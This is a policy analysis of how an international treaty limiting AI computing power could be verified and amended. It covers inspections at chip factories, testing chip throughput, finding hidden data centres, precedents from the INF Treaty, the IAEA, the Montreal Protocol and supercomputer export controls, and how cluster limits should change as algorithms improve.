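*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), proposes inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits at chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check that a factory stays under a production cap or makes only authorised designs. Either check would require inspecting more than one point in the process.

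| Stage | What inspectors can check | Does it separate AI chips from others? | What the owner wants to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Inventory, servicing, hours of use | No | Process settings |
| Wafers | Numbers started, finished and scrapped | No, but it can show the process node | Yields, customers' orders |
| Masks | Which set printed each batch, size of the dies | Partly, by die size | The whole design |
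| Dies | Circuits of a few samples under a microscope | Usually | The whole design |
| HBM | Stacks delivered and stacks installed | Yes, if the chip has HBM | Customers' orders |
| Packaging and final test | Number, memory and speed of finished chips | Yes | Test programs, yields |

Inspectors would start with the lithography machines. ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and the company knows where they went. It also has some idea of how heavily customers use them. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes part of a 26 percent rise in service and upgrade income to heavier use. ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, has long sold maintenance priced by the number of laser pulses fired. If a factory declares 20,000 wafers but has paid for enough pulses to print 40,000, inspectors should ask why.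 A ban on servicing the machines would also end these records.

Chinese-built lithography machines have no foreign paper trail, and The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that their number is about to grow. Inspectors would therefore need to count them as they leave the toolmaker's factory.

Counting the exposures per wafer helps inspectors catch a factory that declares 28 nm car chips but makes chips with finer features. A 7 nm wafer takes around 100 passes through a lithography machine, and a 28 nm wafer takes about half that. Inspectors would also have to compare neighbouring factories. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes "wafer bridges", by which Chinese companies split advanced production between several buildings to get around controls on any one of them.

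Wafers are easier to count than working dies. On the earlier assumptions, 35 percent of Ascend 950 dies work. If SMIC reported 30 percent and kept the difference, it would gain about 7 dies per wafer, or 1.4 H100-equivalents after packaging. At the 11,000 wafers a month that Huawei's 2026 chips require, that would be almost 16,000 H100-equivalents a month, even with every wafer accounted for. False yield reports are especially hard to detect at factories that push DUV machines to their limits, because their true yields are low and erratic. The remedy is to treat rejected dies like working ones and keep them under seal until they are crushed in front of inspectors.

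Inspectors could identify likely AI chips by die size, without studying the design. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. That area holds six phone processors of 137 mm², two Ascend dies of 400 mm², or one H100 die. An inspector could see the difference by looking at a finished wafer. Some gaming and server chips are also large, and an AI chip can be divided into small dies, so inspectors would use die size to decide which products to examine more closely.

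The next step is to look for large blocks of identical matrix circuits, which requires a microscope and destroying a few dies. Car chips can contain these blocks too. The self-driving chip Tesla introduced in 2019, made by Samsung at 14 nm, has two AI processors and a TPP of about 590. Inspectors can measure how much AI arithmetic such a chip does, but the treaty has to set the limit.

Trade secrets are the main obstacle at this stage. The mask files contain the entire design, which usually belongs to the factory's customer. Nvidia, for example, wouldn't want Chinese inspectors to read its files at TSMC. A factory could instead give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change but nothing about the contents. Someone would still have to confirm that the chip matches the file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)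 lists matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved research problem.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more generally that each side must trust the other not to use inspections for spying. That worry would be greatest at EUV factories, where Chinese engineers have the most to learn, and is weaker at a 28 nm factory, whose methods are more than a decade old.

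Inspecting chips at final test would avoid much of this. Factories already power up every AI chip to see which parts work, and inspectors could count the results without seeing the design. But inspectors would have many sites to cover. I-Connect007 reports that the industry association SEMI lists more than 820 assembly and test facilities worldwide. A chip with HBM needs one of the few that do advanced packaging, but a chip without it, such as Groq's, could go to many of the others.

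### Lessons from missiles and plutonium

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which was built at a factory in Votkinsk and had a similar-looking stage. To check that the factory wasn't shipping SS-20s, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside it for thirteen years. They measured every departing vehicle big enough to hold the banned missile, X-rayed rail cars, and could open eight missile canisters a year. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in a similar way.

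This method would suit factories that make lithography machines, which are about as hard to smuggle out as a missile. It would work poorly at chip factories, because a standard carrier of 25 wafers can be lifted by hand and, if filled with Ascend 950s, would hold 250 H100-equivalents. Inspectors at the gate would have to open every parcel. The method would also be hard to staff. Posting 30 inspectors at each factory would take 1,440 people for the 48 advanced logic factories and about 11,000 for 370 factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has roughly 300 inspectors for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

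The IAEA can work with so few inspectors because it relies on accounting. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the books, measure samples, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, such as 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

Wafers are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium dissolved in a plant's tanks and pipes can only be measured with some error. But an average advanced logic factory can process about 32,000 standard wafers a month, and two of those wafers could be enough to exceed MIRI's limit. Undeclared chips also leave no trace in a room comparable to the particles from secret enrichment, which nuclear inspectors can find by wiping surfaces.

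A compute treaty would also differ politically from IAEA safeguards, because it would have to inspect the United States and China above all. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept its safeguards only voluntarily. The INF Treaty is the better precedent for inspecting major powers, since the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's inspectors live next to one of its missile plants.

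### Measuring throughput

Inspectors have to check the throughput listed on a chip's datasheet. They could recalculate it from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, or run a test program on the chip, which usually gives a lower result. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but typically reaches 700 to 800 trillion on large matrix multiplications, partly because it slows its clock to limit power use. A treaty that counted measured speed would let owners have 25 to 40 percent more chips than one that counted the theoretical peak, unless it lowered the limit to match.

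The American rule of January 2026 comes closest to a working model for testing chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedure, a laboratory picks its own samples from a batch and checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its testing fee. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A treaty should copy this requirement because it would expose undisclosed upgrades.

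Sampling works well for checking the declared throughput of a shipment of chips. If 5 percent of the chips were faster than declared, testing 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent were faster, the same chance would require testing about 3,000.

Two features of the rule would have to change. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the tests there, which China wouldn't accept for its own chips. Each side could instead pick the samples it tests, which would stay under joint seal until they reached the laboratory. The laboratory must also confirm that performance is "at or below" the declared figures. A test can prove that a chip reaches a certain speed, but not that it can never go faster. The rule doesn't mention firmware limits or disabled circuits.

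### Chips that could run faster than their rating

The H100's die has 144 processor blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 active to allow for faults. With all 144 working, its TPP would be 17,280 instead of 15,840, a difference small enough that a treaty could ignore it.

The H20 is a harder case. It reportedly has 78 active blocks, which would give it a TPP of about 9,400 at their normal rate. The rest of the reduction, to the official 2,368, comes from running the matrix circuits in those blocks at about a quarter of that rate. Nvidia hasn't published how it does this. If the owner could undo it, only about 27 H20s would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, instead of 107.

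In 2010, buyers of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found that they could often undo such a limit by installing the firmware of a more expensive model, which switched on the card's disabled circuits. Modern AI chips are better protected because they accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. This protection is useful in an export control, where the buyer doesn't have the signing key. It is much less useful in a treaty, because Huawei holds the keys to its own chips and Beijing could order it to remove a cap. Washington could do the same with Nvidia.

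A treaty can avoid this by counting physically possible throughput, but inspectors must then confirm which reductions are permanent. A blown fuse may not be enough, since it often stores a setting that other circuits read and that new firmware might ignore. Cutting a block's power supply inside the chip is more convincing, and inspectors could watch the factory do it and then examine samples. The treaty would also need a standard clock speed, because better cooling and a higher voltage can push many chips somewhat past their rating. The factory's maximum setting would suffice if inspectors could see it at final test.

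This approach would overstate the throughput of some chips whose disabled blocks really are broken. Owners would object, but they could get the lower figure by having those blocks cut off.

### Tracking chips or finding data centres

Recent verification studies express more confidence in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each method stops working, and concludes that tracking new chips stays feasible even under a low limit. Detecting data centres from outside is mostly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and gets much harder below that.

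Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling units that look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip threshold for detection comes from a single open study, in which a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better.

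Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar view by considering training spread over many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government that already had the chips could hide many such clusters. They therefore favor monitoring chip factories, and counted fewer than 20 that make AI chips.

Existing chips are the weak point of that plan. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The Plan A team is less worried about what a cheat could do with diverted chips. Replying to a critic in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team estimates that a secret project would have about one thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal,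 even if the government had prepared well. That might be too little to win a race to superintelligence, but it would be far above MIRI's limit.

These findings apply only partly to older factories. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their study to AI accelerators, and their confidence in tracking depends on TSMC's packaging, three HBM suppliers and ASML's EUV machines. An AI chip made with DUV and without HBM can bypass all of these. The count of fewer than 20 factories also holds only if AI chips come from advanced plants, and it would grow to hundreds if the treaty covered 28 nm.

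Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, but expect secret factories to become possible if the limit falls far enough for simpler chips to matter. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is arguably that low, because six wafers of V100-class chips are enough to reach it, and a research line with the right process could make those. The OECD database includes 145 research and pilot lines, so a treaty would also have to cover the ones capable of making such chips.

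Older chips also lack the security features that would let a newer chip report its location. Inspectors would have to count them in person, or rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider these the methods closest to ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Old chips do help inspectors in one way, by using more electricity. V100s draw about 3.4 times as much power as H100s for the same throughput. A hidden site full of V100s would therefore reach 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can reliably detect it, at around 3,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. But a V100 cluster just above MIRI's limit would draw only a little over 50 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect.

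## How would a treaty be amended, and how should its limits change over time?

The limits in a compute treaty would go out of date within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year from better algorithms. If that continues, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 could when the treaty began. Full amendments take too long to keep up, so the parties would have to let a smaller body change the numerical limits. Adding a class of machines, such as immersion DUV, calls for a slower procedure because it puts duties on factories that had none before.

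### Amendments, annexes and adjustments

A full amendment changes a treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have amended it five times. In 2016 they agreed on the latest amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. It took effect in 2019, but the United States didn't join until 2022. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it.

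States can avoid having to ratify each technical change to a treaty by putting the technical details in an annex with its own amendment procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in an annex, and Article XV sets out how to change the list. A proposal goes to an executive council of 41 states. If the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days, it passes, and it normally takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, a conference of all the parties decides. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents under this procedure, 20 months after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. Even without an objection, the procedure can take about a year.

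The parties can also authorise a body to change certain numbers by vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, the annual meeting of the parties can "adjust" how fast states must cut a chemical that the treaty already covers, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, usually six months after formal notice. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The original text only required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons. An adjustment then required developed countries to stop producing them by 2000, and a later one moved the deadline up to 1996.

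A change agreed under a treaty may still not be enforceable under domestic law. In 2006 a US appeals court held that a later decision by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide wasn't enforceable as American law. Congress had avoided this problem for the phase-out dates by requiring in the Clean Air Act that American deadlines move earlier when the Protocol's do. A compute treaty would need similar laws in each country, or a new limit might bind a government but not its companies.

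### Who can change MIRI's draft

Under MIRI's draft, no change to the treaty needs ratification. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, adopts amendments by consensus. Other governments can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

The treaty's technical body proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods through its Director-General, and either council member can veto them. When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone to change the limits on training, the size of a covered chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. A council member can therefore block one permanently by withholding its approval, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state has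 to object.

Thirty days is long enough to stop a training run that has turned out to be dangerous, but too short for a lower limit on cluster size to have much effect. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and declare their clusters, so an emergency cut from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would probably expire before governments had declared most of the newly covered clusters.

The veto also affects routine changes. Scher and colleagues are right that requiring consensus protects against pressure to relax the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about how fast algorithms were improving, the limit would stay at 16 and become weaker every year as algorithms improved.

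### Which route suits which change

The main text should cover immersion DUV machines when states sign. If the signed treaty names only EUV, adding DUV later should take a full amendment. The change would bring in roughly 100 to 350 more factories, many of them Chinese, and governments that had agreed to inspections at twenty sites could fairly say they hadn't agreed to so many. A slow procedure also does less harm here than it does for the numerical limits, since chip factories take years to build and ASML already knows where its machines are. The annex could hold the details that change more often, such as machine models, overlay limits and spare parts.

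MIRI's draft leaves more to the annex. Its definition of chipmaking equipment already includes lithography, so the technical body could propose listing every immersion DUV machine, and the two council members could let the change pass on their own. This is quick, but it gives no say to the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines.

A delegated body should be able to change the throughput figure, provided the treaty limits how far it can go. The treaty could, for example, let it cut the cluster limit by up to two thirds in any one year, but require the consent of all the major parties to raise it. A new formula for calculating throughput should go through the annex procedure instead, because it can move whole product lines in or out of the treaty, as the United States learned with supercomputers.

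### How the supercomputer limits aged

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The limits depended on the destination. The table shows the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
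|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, mostly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, states that a new desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. By then, many office computers were faster than the machines that had needed a licence in 1996.

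Buyers could also link many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, called the system ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000, and a research centre in India had built its own cluster. An advisory committee examined three other measures of a computer's speed, but none would have dealt with clustering.

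Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found a different fault. The White House had justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about that speed, but only one was when GAO checked. Officials had taken the forecast from industry without a formal study of their own, and had acted without the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. The limit had first lagged behind the market and then moved ahead of it, and both times officials lacked a reliable way to tell where it should be.

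In 2006 the United States replaced the measure. The new one, adjusted peak performance, is

APP = weight × (64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

added up over all the processors in a computer. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were common in scientific supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) set the limit at 0.75, in line with a Wassenaar agreement of December 2005. The bureau explained that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors did in great quantity, and so overstated how useful such machines were for science by as much as a factor of two. It had considered including memory or link bandwidth but found that the alternatives were hard to define or required more trade secrets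 from manufacturers.

The 2006 rule ignored calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That made sense for nuclear simulations, but AI later came to depend on those calculations. At the lower weight, a computer with one H100 scores about 20, far above the 2006 limit. A computer with one Blackwell Ultra, among the strongest AI chips of 2025, scores only about 0.4, which is below the limit. The newer chip has nearly four times the H100's TPP, but Nvidia gave up most of its 64-bit speed.

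TPP could fail in a similar way, because it counts arithmetic and a future kind of AI might depend mainly on memory. MIRI's draft adds up chips across a cluster, which fixes the problem that the auditors found in 2000, but doesn't help if TPP measures the wrong thing. The technical body should regularly review the formula as well as the limit.

### Faster chips push up, better algorithms push down

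Hardware progress creates pressure to raise a limit. If the price of chip performance keeps falling by 30 percent a year, the throughput of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $84,000 in 2030, and many more studios, universities and small companies will own it. They will ask for a higher limit, as the computer industry did in 2001. The largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so any fixed limit soon becomes small compared with the leading companies' training runs.

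The limits in an export control can reasonably rise as commercial chips improve, because the purpose is usually to keep one country ahead of another. A treaty like MIRI's is meant to stop anyone from building an AI system above a certain level of ability, and that level doesn't rise when chips get cheaper. The parties would do better to exempt harmless owners, such as gaming cafés, than to raise the limit for everyone.

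Algorithms pull the other way. At a threefold yearly gain, the throughput that can do the work of 16 H100s falls as follows:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6

The limit falls below one H100 after about two and a half years, before MIRI's first review conference. One RTX 5090 gaming card would be enough to reach it after a little over three years, and one phone with Apple's A18 Pro after six. The later figures are only arithmetic, since a phone with 8 GB of memory couldn't hold most models worth training. But they show why Scher and colleagues don't think lowering the limit could work for long.

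Other estimates differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a lower figure, averaging a factor of 2.3 a year. It puts the total gain over a decade at a factor of about 3,360, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000.

| Yearly gain | Equivalent of 16 H100s after one year | Time until one H100 is enough |
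|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 7 | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.3 | 8 months |

The study with the lower estimate also found that the gains depend on scale. Most came from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large training runs more than small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20 times. This suggests that a small hidden cluster benefits less from new algorithms than a large laboratory does, so the table may overstate how fast a limit of 16 would weaken. But MIRI's limits concern runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, at least a million times larger, where the gains are probably closer to the higher figures.

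An average also hides sudden jumps in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A yearly review could come many months after such a change, which is the best argument for the Director-General's emergency power.

MIRI proposes to solve this by restricting the research. If a ban slowed the yearly algorithmic gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, a limit of 16 H100s would take nearly seven years to shrink to one, instead of two and a half, so even a ban that only partly worked would help a lot. The draft would also ban work on faster AI chips, which would ease the pressure to raise the limit. Governments can destroy surplus chips, but researchers would still know any method that had been published. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost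 impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Fixed, scheduled or rolling limits

A fixed limit is the easiest to write and understand. It also favours whichever party benefits from delay, because the limit stays the same until everyone agrees to change it.

A scheduled limit changes on dates written into the treaty. The cluster limit could start at 16 H100-equivalents and halve every year, much as the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting each chemical. Owners would have time to plan, and the limit would keep falling even if the council members deadlocked. But the drafters would have to guess the right pace in advance. Halving the limit each year would be too slow if algorithms improved threefold in that time, and needlessly strict if the research ban worked.

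A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are easier to hide and small secret factories start to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help with the factories. Lowering the throughput limit therefore strengthens the case for covering older machines. A factory can print V100-class chips without EUV, and one wafer of them holds about 2.8 H100-equivalents. On the halving schedule, the limit would fall to 2 H100-equivalents after three years, so a single stolen wafer could exceed it.

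A rolling limit moves with an outside measure. In an August 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed one for American chip exports (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His "rolling technical threshold" would let companies sell China only chips that are at most slightly better than the best it can make in commercial quantities. Officials would judge chips by TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and intelligence agencies would assess China's abilities every year. To prevent what Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", a second rule would cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's.

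It is hard to decide what China can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four fifths of an H100's throughput, but Huawei has built many of them with dies from TSMC. The Ascend 950PR, whose dies come from SMIC, has half. Nvidia's H200 is therefore 25 percent faster than China's best chip if officials count the 910C, and twice as fast if they count only the 950PR. Production estimates also change quickly. The letter cites a Commerce Department projection that China would make at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million, including chips with stockpiled foreign parts.

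The 10 percent cap might also leave American companies little to sell to China. If half of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026 went to American data centres, the cap would let China add 1.15 million that year, and Chinese companies are already on course to produce about 1.1 million. Counting chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would raise China's allowance, but the cap still fits badly with the letter's other goal of keeping China dependent on American hardware.

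A treaty couldn't use this version, because it moves only upward as China improves and because China wouldn't accept a limit that depended on American intelligence reports. The parties could instead tie a limit to measured algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates such progress partly by finding newer models that match an older one's abilities with less training computation. The technical body in MIRI's draft could do the same with the models it tests, since it would be allowed to evaluate declared training runs. The measure would miss secret advances, and the parties would argue over which abilities to test.

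The limit should probably fall on a modest schedule, with a yearly review that can speed up or pause the fall. If the parties can't agree at a review, the schedule continues. They would still need a way to raise the limit if AI became safer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit in stages. A fixed end date without such conditions would encourage developers to prepare for it, so that they could resume at full speed the next day.

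### Does count-and-cap arms control suit AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI isn't that kind of weapon because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They add that China would sign a treaty and then cheat, while American companies would obey it. Instead of a treaty, they want Washington to withhold chips, tools and expertise from China on its own.

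The point about inventory is right for limits on how people use a finished model, but it's weaker against limits on hardware, since people can count chips and lithography machines. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on tracking hardware, because an export control on lithography tools also requires officials to know where the tools go. The smuggling they describe under today's controls is as much a problem for their policy as for a treaty. They also cite estimates that the West's advantage in these supplies will halve within five to ten years, which would make their policy much less effective.

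Algorithmic progress is a better reason to doubt a cap. A limit in FLOP has to allow for the same amount of computation producing more capable models each year, a problem that the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons didn't have. Missile treaties had a milder version of it. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, and both countries then put several warheads on each missile. Multiple-warhead missiles weren't limited until the next treaty, SALT II, in 1979. That seven-year delay was tolerable for missiles, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, their efficiency would increase about 2,000 times over the same period.

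A treaty therefore can't rely only on counting chips, though counting is still useful. The cap has to be able to fall without a new negotiation, or the parties have to restrict research, and probably both are needed.

### What states would gain and lose from a wider treaty

The United States would gain access to SMIC's factories, which it can slow with export controls but cannot inspect. It would also have to open its own older factories to Chinese inspectors and give up its lead in AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Covering DUV would be a much smaller concession than losing the lead, so a US government willing to sign at all would have little reason to leave DUV out.

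China would lose much more from wider coverage. A treaty limited to EUV would not affect its factories, while one that includes DUV would cover all of its AI chip production and much of its ordinary chip industry. In return, the treaty would cap a rival that has many times its computing power. Dodge and Hochberg themselves argue that slowing everyone down helps China because it is behind. If they are right, Beijing has a reason to accept the wider scope. China could also ask for what export controls now threaten, such as maintenance for its ASML machines.

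MIRI's withdrawal clause would make that bargain harder to reach. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its covered clusters and other assets that could help to build superintelligence. The draft gives the example of equipment for making advanced chips, which it defines as chips of 28 nm or better. If China left, it would therefore have to give up the machines that make its car chips as well as those that make its AI chips. The United States and the Netherlands, where ASML builds its machines, would face the same loss if they left. Few governments would sign a treaty with that clause. A narrower clause, covering only equipment in factories that had made AI chips, would be easier to accept, but it would leave the departing state with chipmaking equipment it could use to rebuild. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, so that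 members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

Supplier states have a separate complaint, which is that they would have little say over the controls they must apply. The MATCH Act, the US bill on chipmaking equipment, would give allies 150 days to match American controls. Under MIRI's draft, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would agree in advance to amendments that the United States and China can make without them. A treaty could address this by adapting the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, so that covering new equipment would require the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the states that make chips or chipmaking machines.

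States that stay outside would lose more under a wide treaty than under a narrow one. MIRI's draft denies them AI chips and the machines to make them. It also forbids members to sell them any other chip made at 28 nm or better without the technical body's permission. This rule would cover the processors in most phones and many cars. It would put strong pressure on these states to join, but it could also hurt ordinary people in countries with no AI industry, and the technical body would have to process a huge number of permits. A general licence for consumer goods would avoid most of the harm and most of the permits.

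The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes rewards for joining, including access to the members' monitored computing power and help with the costs of inspection, which are hardest for small economies to bear. A country without a chip factory would lose almost nothing from wider coverage of old equipment, so access to computing power may be enough to persuade it to sign. Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which have older factories or packaging plants, would have to host inspectors and would have more to bargain for.
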